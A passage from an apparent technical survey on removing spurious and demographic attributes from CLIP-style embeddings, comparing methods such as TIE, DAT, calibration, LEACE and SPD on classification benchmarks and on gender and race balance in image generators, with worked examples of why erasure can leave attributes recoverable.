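The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. DAT* uses CLIP's predictions of each reference image's attribute. BiomedCLIP is a version of CLIP for medical images. In ISIC, the task is to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, and the spurious attribute is the presence of coloured patches beside the lesion. In the COVID-19 dataset, the task is to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the spurious attribute is gender. FMoW has satellite images of 62 kinds of site, and the groups are world regions.

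| Encoder and test set | Unmodified | Calibrated projection | TIE | TIE* | DAT | DAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, Waterbirds | 41.4 | 55.0 | 71.4 | 61.2 | 75.1 | 64.0 |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 31.9 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 61.6 | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 35.4 | 64.8 | 53.0 | 34.1 | 75.1 | 63.7 |
| ViT-B/32, CelebA | 78.9 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 73.4 | 77.7 | 84.6 | 82.0 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
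| ResNet-50, CelebA | 69.7 | 69.1 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 80.8 | 78.5 |
| BiomedCLIP, ISIC | 42.2 | 21.4 | 65.9 | 61.1 | – | – |
| BiomedCLIP, COVID-19 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 52.2 | 50.2 | 65.2 | 72.4 |
| ViT-L/14, FMoW | 18.1 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.8 | 27.8 | 18.6 |

The first four columns come from Lu and colleagues, and the last two come from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, who made some mistakes when copying their baselines from the earlier paper. For example, they list RoboShot's worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds as 69.6% instead of 26.6%.

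TIE improved on the unmodified model in every row. Guessing the attribute barely lowered scores on CelebA with two of the three encoders, probably because CLIP recognises gender easily. On Waterbirds it lowered them by 10 to 19 points, and with ViT-L/14, TIE* also reduced average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.0%. Lu and colleagues closed most of the gap for ViT-B/32 by training a small separate network on 1,000 pictures with labelled backgrounds and using its guesses instead of CLIP's.

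With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, TIE* did slightly worse than no correction, and calibrated projection beat even the version with true background labels. Lu and colleagues suspect that this encoder's text and image directions for the background do not match well. But TIE* could also have failed because it predicted backgrounds incorrectly.

DAT had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with all three encoders. It also raised worst-group accuracy with ALIGN from 50.3% to 73.4%, whereas RoboShot lowered it. On CelebA with ViT-B/32, however, DAT was slightly worse than the unmodified model and 4 points worse than TIE. On FMoW, DAT* lost almost all of DAT's gain.

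The COVID-19 figures are weak evidence. Most match fractions of 23 or 29 images, such as 13/29 for the unmodified model and 21/29 for DAT*, so one X-ray probably changes the result by 3 or 4 percentage points. The small number of images may also explain why guessed genders appear to work better than true ones.

### Does a shifted embedding resemble a real picture's?

For each of 1,000 embeddings, Dunlap and colleagues found the nearest real test image and checked whether it came from the intended domain and the right class. The table gives the percentage that matched on domain, then the percentage that matched on class.

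| Test set | Original embeddings | Shifted embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.0 / 95.7 | 90.6 / 95.3 |
| DomainNet | 81.3 / 91.4 | 85.4 / 87.3 |
| Bird paintings | 99.9 / 73.3 | 99.6 / 54.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 98.5 / 96.2 | 73.3 / 55.1 |

By this test, the embedding of a Waterbirds picture shifted to the other background is almost as easy to classify as that of a real one. For the paintings, the shifted embeddings have the right style but often the wrong species. On DomainNet, shifted embeddings also did better than pictures restyled by an image generator (69.3 / 77.1). That generator dates from before 2022 and often produced poor pictures, so the comparison is weak evidence about current image editors.

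Even an embedding far from all real pictures has a nearest neighbour among them, and that neighbour may well have the right background. Finding a neighbour with the right background therefore doesn't show that the embedding is close to any real picture.

The scores are also a poor predictor of whether the copies are useful. On Colored MNIST, only 55% of the neighbours showed the right digit, yet the copies raised accuracy by 18 points. On Waterbirds, when f was trained with the alignment loss alone, 86% of the neighbours had the right background and 95% had the right class, but the copies lowered accuracy on mismatched backgrounds. Training on shifted embeddings can make a classifier ignore colour even if the embeddings don't resemble any real picture, as long as colour no longer predicts the label.

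TIE instead moves the average water coordinate to zero, which is halfway between land and water in the model of Lu and colleagues, where few real bird pictures would be. The moved embedding only has to fall on the right side of the boundary between the classes, and isn't meant to look like a picture of the same bird on land.

Studies of generative models suggest that a shift can work even when the text direction is quite inaccurate. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared emotion directions inside Qwen3-VL, a chat model that accepts images. Directions from text had a cosine of only about 0.24 with directions from face photographs. Yet adding the text directions to the model's internal image representations raised the probability of the matching emotion almost as much as adding the image directions. *Cross-modal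 Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found a cosine of 0.47 for happy versus sad in another model, and steering across modalities worked better where the cosine was higher.

At a cosine of 0.24, a step of length 1 moves the representation by 0.24 along the image direction and by 0.97 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular movement does no visible harm if the output does not depend on it, but it may take the representation to a point unlike any that a real picture produces. These results concern activations inside generative models, and CLIP's joint space may behave differently.

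### Are these methods still zero-shot?

LADS is not presented as zero-shot, because it trains on labelled pictures, though none from the new domain. Whether TIE is zero-shot is less clear. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that both TIE and TIE* need additional data to set the step size. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues add that TIE's public code computes the step size from the training split of the test dataset. The training pictures need no class labels, and for TIE* they need no attribute labels either. But the step size is an average over pictures, so a user with only one picture and a phrase cannot compute it.

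Yalavarthi and colleagues instead use a sparse autoencoder to find directions for the named attribute, then project them out of the embeddings of pictures that seem affected by it. They describe the method as needing no additional data, but it uses the embeddings of a whole dataset to estimate class centres and choose its settings. With ViT-L/14, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.7% on Waterbirds and 85.2% on CelebA, both higher than TIE*. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, it reached only 52.8%, compared with 61.2% for TIE*.

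DAT needs much more. For Waterbirds, it uses 56 pictures from each of the four groups, including every waterbird on land in the training set. DAT* predicts the background of these pictures but still groups them by their true class. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call DAT zero-shot because the reference pictures do not change the model's weights, but by that definition a nearest-neighbour classifier with thousands of labelled examples would also be zero-shot. They also used λ = 10 for DAT and λ = 1 for DAT* on Waterbirds, and a user without labelled pictures could not check that choice.

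A fairer comparison for DAT is with methods that learn from labelled pictures. On Waterbirds, the adapters of Zhang and Ré, which train on the full labelled set, beat DAT by 3.6 points with ViT-L/14 and 8.6 points with ResNet-50. DAT comes fairly close with only 224 labelled reference pictures and no training, but much of its advantage over TIE probably comes from those labels.

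## Debiasing text-to-image generation through the text encoder

An image generator uses text embeddings to draw new pictures, whereas a classifier compares them with existing ones. If the embedding of "doctor" leans toward "male", nearly all the generated doctors may be men. A classifier should ignore gender, but a generator has to give each doctor a particular appearance, so researchers usually aim for an even mix of genders across many pictures.

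### How a prompt steers the generator

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. The text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and the denoising network reads these vectors at every step through its cross-attention layers. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, explain how this works. Each layer multiplies the vector cᵢ of token i by two matrices, which gives a key and a value:

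kᵢ = W_k cᵢ
vᵢ = W_v cᵢ

Each position in the unfinished picture has a query q. The layer compares q with all the keys and gives that position an average of the values, weighted toward tokens whose keys match q. If the vector for "doctor" has a male component, W_v can carry it into every part of the picture that attends to that word.

Classification and search use a single pooled vector for the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has no input for a pooled vector, so debiasing has to change the token vectors. Chuang and colleagues multiply the prompt embedding by a matrix, but they do not specify whether they multiply every token's vector or which vectors they used to compute the matrix. These details could matter because each token's vector in CLIP's text encoder depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "a photo of a doctor", the vector for "photo" contains nothing about the profession,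 while the end-of-text vector can summarise the whole prompt. A matrix computed from end-of-text vectors may therefore work poorly on the other tokens' vectors.

Other methods make this explicit. *MIST* (2024) edits cross-attention through the end-of-text token. *Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) changes only the pooled CLIP vector, in a newer generator that takes this vector as input.

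### One matrix for all prompts

Chuang and colleagues tested calibration on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022). They had GPT-4 list 100 professions, used 80 to compute the matrix and kept 20 for testing. The prompts in each counterfactual pair had the same profession but different genders or races (White, Black, Asian, Indian or Latino). They left out the initial projection because they aimed for balance. The matrix can be applied to any prompt.

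They generated 100 pictures per profession with and without the matrix, using the same random seeds, and had CLIP label them. They then measured the discrepancy from an even mix:

√( Σₐ (pₐ − 1/|A|)² )

Here pₐ is the share of pictures with attribute value a, and |A| is the number of values. With two genders, the discrepancy is 0 for an even mix and 0.71 if every picture shows the same gender. The table gives averages for the 20 unseen professions.

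| Measure | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between paired prompts | 0.54 → 0.16 | 0.69 → 0.26 |
| Discrepancy, labelled by CLIP | 0.412 → 0.354 | 0.528 → 0.455 |
| Discrepancy, labelled by people | 0.472 → 0.372 | 0.723 → 0.589 |

The average share of the more common gender fell from 79% to 75% by CLIP's labels and from 83% to 76% by human labels. The improvement was about as large on the 20 unseen professions as on the 80 used to compute the matrix, where the gender discrepancy fell from 0.472 to 0.395. But results varied widely between professions, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a few of the 20 could account for much of the average change.

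Human labels matter here because CLIP may share the bias under study. If it associates doctors with men, it may label a woman in a white coat as male. Chuang and colleagues also tried a classifier trained on FairFace, but it worked poorly on generated pictures. Human labels showed much less racial variety in the original pictures than CLIP's labels did (0.723 against 0.528), and a larger improvement after debiasing.

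The human test also has weaknesses. The number of pictures per profession is given as 25 in the main text but 100 in the appendix. With 25, even a perfectly balanced generator would have an average gender discrepancy of about 0.11 by chance. The score also excluded any pictures that annotators marked as unidentifiable, so the test would miss damage that made people unrecognisable.

The matrix failed on some professions. Generated images of carpenters still showed men, and images of mathematicians showed little more racial variety than before. Chuang and colleagues attribute the result for mathematicians to the profession's strong association with historical figures. "Mathematician" was one of the 80 professions used to compute the matrix, so the failure was not due to the word being left out.

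The same approach works for backgrounds. Chuang and colleagues used a pair of prompts for each of 100 animal names, one with a water background and one with a land background. Before calibration, all their sample pictures for "a photo of a waterbird" had water in the background, but afterwards some had land. They give no figures for this test.

### Why a neutral embedding does not give balanced pictures

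Calibration reduced the distance between paired gender prompts by 70%, but reduced the gender discrepancy in CLIP's labels by only 14%. One likely reason is that the denoising network has learned its own associations. If most doctors in its training pictures were men, it may generate mostly men even when the prompt embedding contains no information about gender.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LightFair*, found evidence that both the text encoder and the denoising network contribute to bias. Across 80 occupations, the more a prompt's embedding leaned toward pictures of one gender, the more the generated pictures favoured one gender. They also concluded that the denoising network amplifies the text encoder's bias, because the imbalance was larger among picture embeddings than among text embeddings. The evidence for amplification is weaker, because cosines between texts and cosines between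 pictures are not on the same scale.

*FAIRT2V* (2026) attributes gender bias in video generators mainly to the text encoder. However, it finds that small changes to a neutral prompt's embedding do not reliably control gender, so its method adds explicitly male and female versions of the prompt as reference points.

### When the prompt names a gender

In March 2026, Lian and colleagues compared their partial removal with the older methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 100 pictures for each of 34 occupations and used BLIP-2 to label the gender. Three people labelled the pictures for the five occupations with the greatest gender imbalance in the unmodified model.

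They also tested prompts that name a gender, such as "a photo of a male doctor". The CLIP score measures how well these pictures match their prompts. The last column shows how often people saw the requested gender in the pictures for the five prompts with the lowest CLIP scores in the unmodified model.

| Method | Discrepancy, all occupations | Discrepancy, five most skewed | CLIP score | Requested gender shown |
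|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 0.586 | 32.8 | 75.4% |
| Projection | 0.396 | 0.284 | 19.7 | 53.4% |
| Calibration | 0.415 | 0.292 | 20.7 | 56.6% |
| Partial removal | 0.397 | 0.288 | 24.2 | 74.6% |

Calibration reduced the average discrepancy by 13%, close to the 14% that Chuang and colleagues found with CLIP's labels. All three methods roughly halved the discrepancy for the five most skewed occupations. These occupations account for more than half of each method's average improvement, if BLIP-2 and the human annotators agree on them.

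Projection and calibration did badly on prompts that specified a gender, as their design suggests. Calibration moves "male doctor" and "female doctor" close together, so the generator receives almost the same input for both. Partial removal keeps over a third of the gender component, which probably explains why it followed these prompts almost as often as the unmodified model. But its CLIP score fell by more than a quarter, so the pictures matched their prompts less well even when the gender was right.

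Each prompt in this test asks for the gender that the unmodified model already favours, so the test doesn't show whether a debiased model can still draw a female engineer on request. Lian and colleagues chose these prompts because debiased models often fail to draw the previously dominant group. The five prompts also seem unusual, since even the unmodified model got the gender wrong in a quarter of the pictures. The annotators replaced any picture they were unsure of or disagreed about, so ambiguous faces did not count against any method.

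Debiasing need not make explicit requests for a gender fail. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked the newer Stable Diffusion XL for each gender in 83 occupations, and only 2.4% of the pictures showed the wrong one. Removing a gender subspace learned from labelled data lowered this to 0.8%. It also lowered the average share of the more common gender on neutral prompts from 83.3% to 78.7%.

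Other methods did far worse in the same test. With the learned tokens of Berg and colleagues, 42.5% of pictures showed the wrong gender. DeAR, which trains a network to correct embeddings, had an error rate of 44.6%. Its error rate was 89% for one gender and 0% for the other, because almost every picture showed the same gender regardless of the prompt.

A simple safeguard is to skip debiasing when the prompt names a gender. This would not help with historical scenes, where the period or place implies who should appear even if the prompt names no gender or race. A single matrix for all prompts applies the same correction to a request for a medieval king as to one for a present-day manager. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *FairFlow* that Google paused its Gemini model's generation of people after a public backlash over historically inaccurate pictures. The tests by Chuang and colleagues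 and by Lian and colleagues use plain occupation prompts, so they do not measure this kind of error.

### Editing the generator's attention weights

Gandikota and colleagues leave the text embeddings alone and change the matrices W_k and W_v that read them. To balance a profession with embedding c, they set a new target for its value:

v* = W_old (c + Σₐ αₐ a)

Here W_old is the original matrix, a is the embedding of an attribute word such as "female", and αₐ sets how much of it to add. The new matrix W minimises

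Σ ‖Wc − v*‖² + Σ ‖Wc′ − W_old c′‖²

where the first sum covers the professions to edit and the second covers concepts c′ that should stay the same. The solution has a closed form. For an edited profession, the result is much like adding attribute vectors to its embedding. The second sum limits side effects, such as a change to "doctor" that also makes teachers female.

They find the amounts αₐ by generating pictures, labelling them with CLIP, adjusting αₐ and repeating until the shares are within 5 percentage points of the target. They then add the profession to the concepts to preserve. Calibration doesn't use feedback from the pictures, but its matrix covers professions that nobody listed.

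Across 35 professions, the average share of the more common gender was about 84% in the original model, 78% with the method of Chuang and colleagues, and 61% with the new method, which edits attention weights. Chuang and colleagues' method increased the skew for "analyst", one of the five professions that the paper lists separately. However, the comparison favours the new method because CLIP labelled the pictures both for tuning αₐ and for the final score.

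Han and colleagues got a different result on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table shows their imbalance score, which is zero for an even mix, and how similar the debiased pictures are to the originals.

| Method | Gender imbalance | Similarity, gender | Race imbalance | Similarity, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | – | 0.63 | – |
| Chuang and colleagues | 0.43 | 70.0 | 0.49 | 67.4 |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 0.90 | 87.9 | 0.50 | 80.5 |
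| Han and colleagues | 0.33 | 75.3 | 0.40 | 77.5 |

Here the older method halved the gender imbalance, while editing the attention weights slightly increased it. For race, both reduced the imbalance by about the same amount, but editing the weights changed the pictures less. The two studies used different professions and prompts, and perhaps different settings for the baselines, so it is unclear which ranking holds in general.

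Han and colleagues' own method fine-tunes the text encoder until each neutral prompt is equally close to the average picture of each group. It uses the original encoder for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the general scene forms, and the fine-tuned one after that. Switching earlier added stray objects to some pictures.

### What counts as balanced

Chuang and colleagues, Lian and colleagues, and Sambandham and Schön all aim for equal shares of each group. Sambandham and Schön explain that choosing a separate target for each profession would be subjective. Equal shares are also a choice, since someone might prefer pictures that match the actual workforce or a country's population. Calibration cannot aim for a particular mix, because it makes prompts equally similar to each group and the resulting shares depend on the generator. Gandikota and colleagues can set any target ratio,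 and Han and colleagues can adjust theirs with one parameter.

Attributes with more than two values also complicate measurement. The maximum discrepancy is 0.71 for two values but 0.89 for five, so the gender and race figures of Chuang and colleagues are not directly comparable. As a share of the maximum, the human-rated discrepancy fell from 67% to 53% for gender and from 81% to 66% for race. Sambandham and Schön use entropy instead:

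H = −Σₐ pₐ log_N pₐ

For any number N of possible values, H is 1 for an even mix and 0 if all pictures show one group. Neither measure is useful if the labels are wrong. Gandikota and colleagues do not score race because they consider both CLIP and people unreliable at judging it from pictures. These studies treat gender as binary, partly because they lack suitable classifiers for other genders.

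Balancing one attribute can disturb another. Gandikota and colleagues found that 48% of the pictures for "a black person" showed men, compared with 96% for "a native american person". Adding more Native American people to a set of pictures could therefore also add more men. Harmless-looking words such as "successful" also shift the gender balance, with 50% men for "person" and 88% for "successful person".

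### Do these methods work on newer generators?

Many newer generators use a different design. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, both from 2024, combine CLIP with T5, a language model trained only on text. T5 does not share an embedding space with images, but calibration needs only the differences between prompts, so it could in principle use T5's vectors too. These generators also replace cross-attention with joint attention, in which image and text vectors update each other in every layer, so correcting the text vectors before generation controls less of what happens later.

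Sambandham and Schön adapted the method of Chuang and colleagues to two newer generators, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They report that their own method increased diversity significantly more than this adapted version while keeping the requested profession recognisable. They checked recognisability by asking several visual question-answering models whether the person in the picture was, for example, a carpenter. Using CLIP for this check would have been circular, because it also encodes the prompts.

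The method adds an attribute instead of removing one. To get a vector for "female", it subtracts the embedding of "a doctor" from that of "a female doctor" and averages such differences over ten professions. For each new picture, it picks an attribute at random, in proportions the user sets, and adds that attribute's vector to the prompt's embedding. Gender is then no longer left to the generator when the prompt is neutral.

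The strength needed to change the depicted gender depends on the profession. On FLUX.1, carpenters became female at a strength of about 0.75, while nurses became male only at about 1.5. Above 3, the pictures stopped resembling the profession. Changing the pooled CLIP vector was enough to change the gender, although T5's vectors still encoded the original prompt. However, *removing* gender from the CLIP vector may not be enough to remove the bias, because any association in T5's vectors would remain.

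Chen and colleagues argue that corrections to the text can miss bias that forms inside the generator. They ran FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 on two prompts with the same random seed, copied one layer's output from the second run into the first, and measured how much closer the first picture came to the second. A few layers produced most of the effect. Stereotypes entered from the text in the middle layers and spread through the picture in later layers. Their method therefore adds learned directions at these layers and leaves the prompt embedding unchanged.

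Phrases can still supply the directions for such internal corrections. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) computes these directions from contrasting prompts and adds them to the output of cross-attention. It reportedly reduces the average gap between groups by up to 87% across four generators, including SANA, whose text encoder is a language model rather than CLIP. All these experiments use generators with public weights. Users of a closed commercial generator can usually rewrite the prompt but not change the embeddings or internal layers.

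## What stays recoverable and what is damaged after removal

A correction can make predictions or generated images fairer while most of the information about the attribute stays in the embeddings. Whether this matters depends on whether the goal is equal similarity to a few chosen prompts, linear guardedness or statistical independence. A method can achieve one of these without the others.

### Equal similarity does not prevent recovery

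Removing the difference between the embeddings of "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" from image embeddings makes every image equally similar to both prompts. Linear guardedness is a stronger condition, which holds when no linear predictor of gender does better than a constant guess across the whole collection of embeddings. Independence requires the embeddings to have the same distribution for men and women, so no predictor of any kind can tell them apart.

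Suppose the text-defined direction for gender is (1, 0), but image embeddings average (0.6, 0.4) for men and (−0.6, −0.4) for women. Deleting the first coordinate leaves averages of (0, 0.4) and (0, −0.4). Each image is now equally similar to both gender prompts, but a linear probe (a linear classifier trained to predict gender) can still use the second coordinate.

Linear guardedness does not imply independence either. Suppose the remaining coordinate is 0 for every woman and either 1 or −1, equally often, for men. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from it, but squaring the coordinate reveals everyone's gender. Guardedness refers only to convex losses such as the one logistic regression minimises, so a hand-picked cut-off at 0.5 would still label three quarters of people correctly in a group with equal numbers of women and men. Similarly, *Fairness and Robustness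 of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that a linear probe could not predict patients' race from the embeddings of some models, while a small neural network could.

### Gender in debiased word embeddings

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the word embeddings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased. They also tested a version of GloVe embeddings trained to push gender into a single coordinate that users could drop. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and measured the original bias of all other words by their dot product with the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she".

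They then clustered the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups, using only the debiased vectors. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words in the first set of vectors and 85.6% in the second. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy in the first set and 96.5% in the second, compared with 98.3% and 98.7% before debiasing.

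Debiasing changed how words relate to "he" and "she" but barely changed how they relate to one another. "Nurse" was no longer closer to female words than to male words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's bias but does not determine it.

The labels in these tests come from the original embeddings, and the most biased words also differ in topic. For example, "training camp" is male-biased and "breastfeeding" is female-biased. An eraser that made such words impossible to sort by label would have to remove part of the difference between sport and childcare.

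### Learning the directions from labels

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection in *Null It Out*. The method uses labelled examples to find the directions. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps on the result until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label.

On GloVe words labelled by their original bias, 35 rounds of removal reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. In another test, deleting the differences between ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", left linear accuracy at 80.7%, while deleting ten learned directions reduced it to 54.4%. Directions defined by text can therefore miss much of the linear signal, even when the word pairs are sensible.

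The method does more damage when the attribute is correlated with the class. Ravfogel and colleagues predicted the sentiment of tweets in two dialects, African American English and Standard American English. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, removing dialect lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, removing dialect lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Some of the 84% came from using dialect as a shortcut. But 67% is well below the 76% the classifier reached without that shortcut, so the removal probably destroyed real evidence about sentiment.

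Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) explain this damage in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. If gender and profession are correlated, a classifier trained to predict gender can also rely on profession features because they widen the margin between the two classes, even when gender features alone would give perfect accuracy. Deleting the classifier's direction then removes part of the profession signal and mixes the rest with gender. Kumar et al. prove that this can make a profession classifier use gender when it did not before, and that enough rounds of removal can erase the whole embedding.

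### LEACE and the smallest sufficient change

Linear guardedness does not require many rounds of deletion. *LEACE* (2023) proves that embeddings E linearly guard an attribute Z exactly when

Cov(E, Z) = 0

so that no coordinate of the embedding is correlated with the attribute. For an attribute with values 0 and 1, where p is the share of pictures with value 1,

Cov(E, Z) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average embeddings for the two attribute values, so the condition holds exactly when they are equal. With a convex loss, a linear predictor cannot do better on the actual embeddings than it would if each were replaced by the average for its attribute value. If the averages are equal, the predictor would then give every picture the same output, so it cannot beat a constant guess.

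An eraser for such an attribute only has to delete the direction d = m₁ − m₀. Every projection that deletes this direction alone, and keeps the overall average μ in place, has the form

r(x) = x − (w·(x − μ)) d, with w·d = 1

The vector w determines how far each embedding moves along d. Orthogonal projection uses w = d/‖d‖². LEACE, the method that the paper introduces, chooses the w that changes the embeddings least on average:

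w = Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. For example, let d = (1, 1), and let the embeddings have a variance of 4 on the first axis and 1 on the second, with no correlation between the axes. Orthogonal projection uses w = (0.5, 0.5) and moves the embeddings by an average squared distance of 2.5. LEACE uses w = (0.2, 0.8), which relies more on the less variable axis, and the distance falls to 1.6.

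The best eraser is an orthogonal projection only in special cases, such as when the embeddings vary equally in all directions. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest position on a given plane, but the guardedness condition fixes only the direction to delete and leaves the choice of plane open, so projecting onto a different plane can move the points less on average.

The choice of w matters for zero-shot classifiers because they keep their class prompts as weights, so two projections that delete the same directions can lead to different predictions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that the predictions are the same if a linear classifier is retrained after the projection without regularisation. For classifiers that are not retrained this way, Holstege et al. choose the projection that preserves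 the covariance between the embeddings and the class.

LEACE needs attribute-labeled images to estimate d, and a text-only method has none. The text-only method's projection guards the image embeddings only if d lies in the attribute subspace it deletes. This is unlikely when the same concept has different directions in text and images.

When labels are available, LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than iterative nullspace projection. In a test on part-of-speech tags in the language model BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of iterative nullspace projection deleted 360 and still left some linear signal. In another test, LEACE erased gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between the shares of men and women it classified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier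 on the erased embeddings raised the gap to 0.158. Guardedness over the whole collection does not rule out this gap, because the gap compares men and women within the same profession.

### Deleting coordinates or subspaces

Some methods edit individual coordinates of the embedding instead of directions. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, introduced CLIP-clip, which measures how informative each coordinate is about gender and drops the top 100 from image and text embeddings. Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, object that this treats the coordinates as independent and that dropping them can distort the embedding's meaning. Their method, SFID, trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the attribute. It then replaces the coordinates most important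 to the forest's predictions with their averages over pictures for which those predictions had low confidence.

An attribute may not align with individual coordinates. If a gender direction were spread evenly over 512 coordinates, dropping 100 of them would leave 90% of its length. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed SPD, which uses iterative nullspace projection to delete a chosen number of directions and then adds the same neutral vector to every embedding. They compared the two approaches by training linear probes on FairFace embeddings from a mid-sized CLIP model. The table shows the probes' accuracy, in per cent, at predicting the attribute that each method had tried to remove.

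| Attribute | Unmodified | SFID, 100 coordinates | SPD, 1 direction | SPD, 5 directions | SPD, 10 directions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.7 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 67.7 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| Race | 71.4 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 27.5 | 19.1 | 14.3 |
| Age | 60.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 11.1 |

Replacing almost a fifth of the coordinates barely affected the probes, while deleting five directions removed much of the signal and lowered accuracy for the other attributes by less than 2 points. Deleting ten directions for race lowered the accuracy for gender from 94.7% to 68.3%, and deleting ten for age lowered the accuracy for race from 71.4% to 30.8%.

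The weak effect of removing one direction does not show that gender information is spread over several, although Zhao and colleagues infer this about attribute information. SPD deletes the weight vector of a trained classifier, which can differ from the difference between the two gender groups' average embeddings. Deleting that difference instead would be enough for linear guardedness on the data used to estimate it.

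The evidence that attributes share coordinates is also mixed. Of the 100 most important coordinates for each attribute, gender shared 37 with race and 31 with age, but age and race shared only 20, about as many as two random lists would. The lists also change between datasets, which is a stronger objection to editing coordinates. Only 40 of the top 100 coordinates for gender on FairFace were also in the top 100 on FACET.

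### Why guarding everyone conflicts with guarding each class

An embedding can be linearly guarded over a whole collection and still reveal the attribute among pictures of the same class, which is called conditional leakage. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) proves that if the class and the attribute are associated, an embedding cannot be linearly guarded both over the whole collection and within each class unless it loses its linear class signal.

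The proof splits the covariance into parts. Let W be the class, with values 0 and 1, and let q be the share of pictures in class 1. Within class w, let ρ_w be the share of pictures with the attribute, μ_w the average embedding, and c_w the covariance between embedding and attribute. Then

Cov(E, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Guardedness within each class makes c₀ and c₁ zero, and guardedness over the whole collection makes the left side zero, so the last term must also be zero. Therefore, either the attribute is equally common in both classes, or the two classes have the same average embedding and no linear class signal remains.

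Two dimensions are enough to show the conflict. Suppose the first axis represents the bird (1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds) and the second the background (1 for water, −1 for land). Half the pictures show waterbirds, and 90% of the birds in each class are on their usual background.

| Group | Share of pictures | Embedding | After global erasure | After within-class erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
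| Waterbird on water | 45% | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | (1, −1) | 1.8 | 1 |
| Landbird on land | 45% | (−1, −1) | −0.2 | −1 |
| Landbird on water | 5% | (−1, 1) | −1.8 | −1 |

Most water pictures show waterbirds and most land pictures show landbirds, so the average bird and background coordinates are (0.8, 1) for water pictures and (−0.8, −1) for land pictures. Global erasure removes the direction between these averages, (1.6, 2). This leaves only the bird coordinate minus 0.8 times the background coordinate, which averages zero for both backgrounds. Among waterbirds, however, this value still identifies the background, because it is 0.2 on water and 1.8 on land. The two common groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, are also only 0.4 apart instead of 2 on the bird axis, so a little noise would make a classifier confuse them.

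Within-class erasure deletes only the background axis. The classes stay 2 apart, and within each class the embedding no longer predicts the background. Across the whole collection it still does, because waterbirds are usually on water. Deleting the class signal as well would prevent this, but it would leave nothing in the embedding.

The conflict remains even with more thorough erasure. He et al. prove that if an embedding is fully independent of the attribute but still informative about an associated class, it must contain some information about the attribute within a class. The projection of Holstege et al., which preserves the class covariance, must also leave the attribute partly predictable by a linear model within a class.

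He and colleagues therefore propose task-conditional LEACE, which deletes c₀ and c₁, at most two directions, and keeps any information about the attribute that can be inferred from the class. Fitting it requires pictures labelled with both class and attribute, but the fitted map is the same for every picture and needs no labels. Chuang and colleagues' calibration prompt pairs have a similar aim in text, because both prompts in a pair name the same class.

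### Tests on faces and chest X-rays

He and colleagues measured leakage by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen picture with the attribute gets a higher score than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On CelebA, they tested 85 pairs of facial attributes, using one in each pair as the class and the other as the sensitive attribute, with four image encoders that included CLIP and SigLIP. They fitted the eraser, trained the attackers and tested them on pictures of different people.

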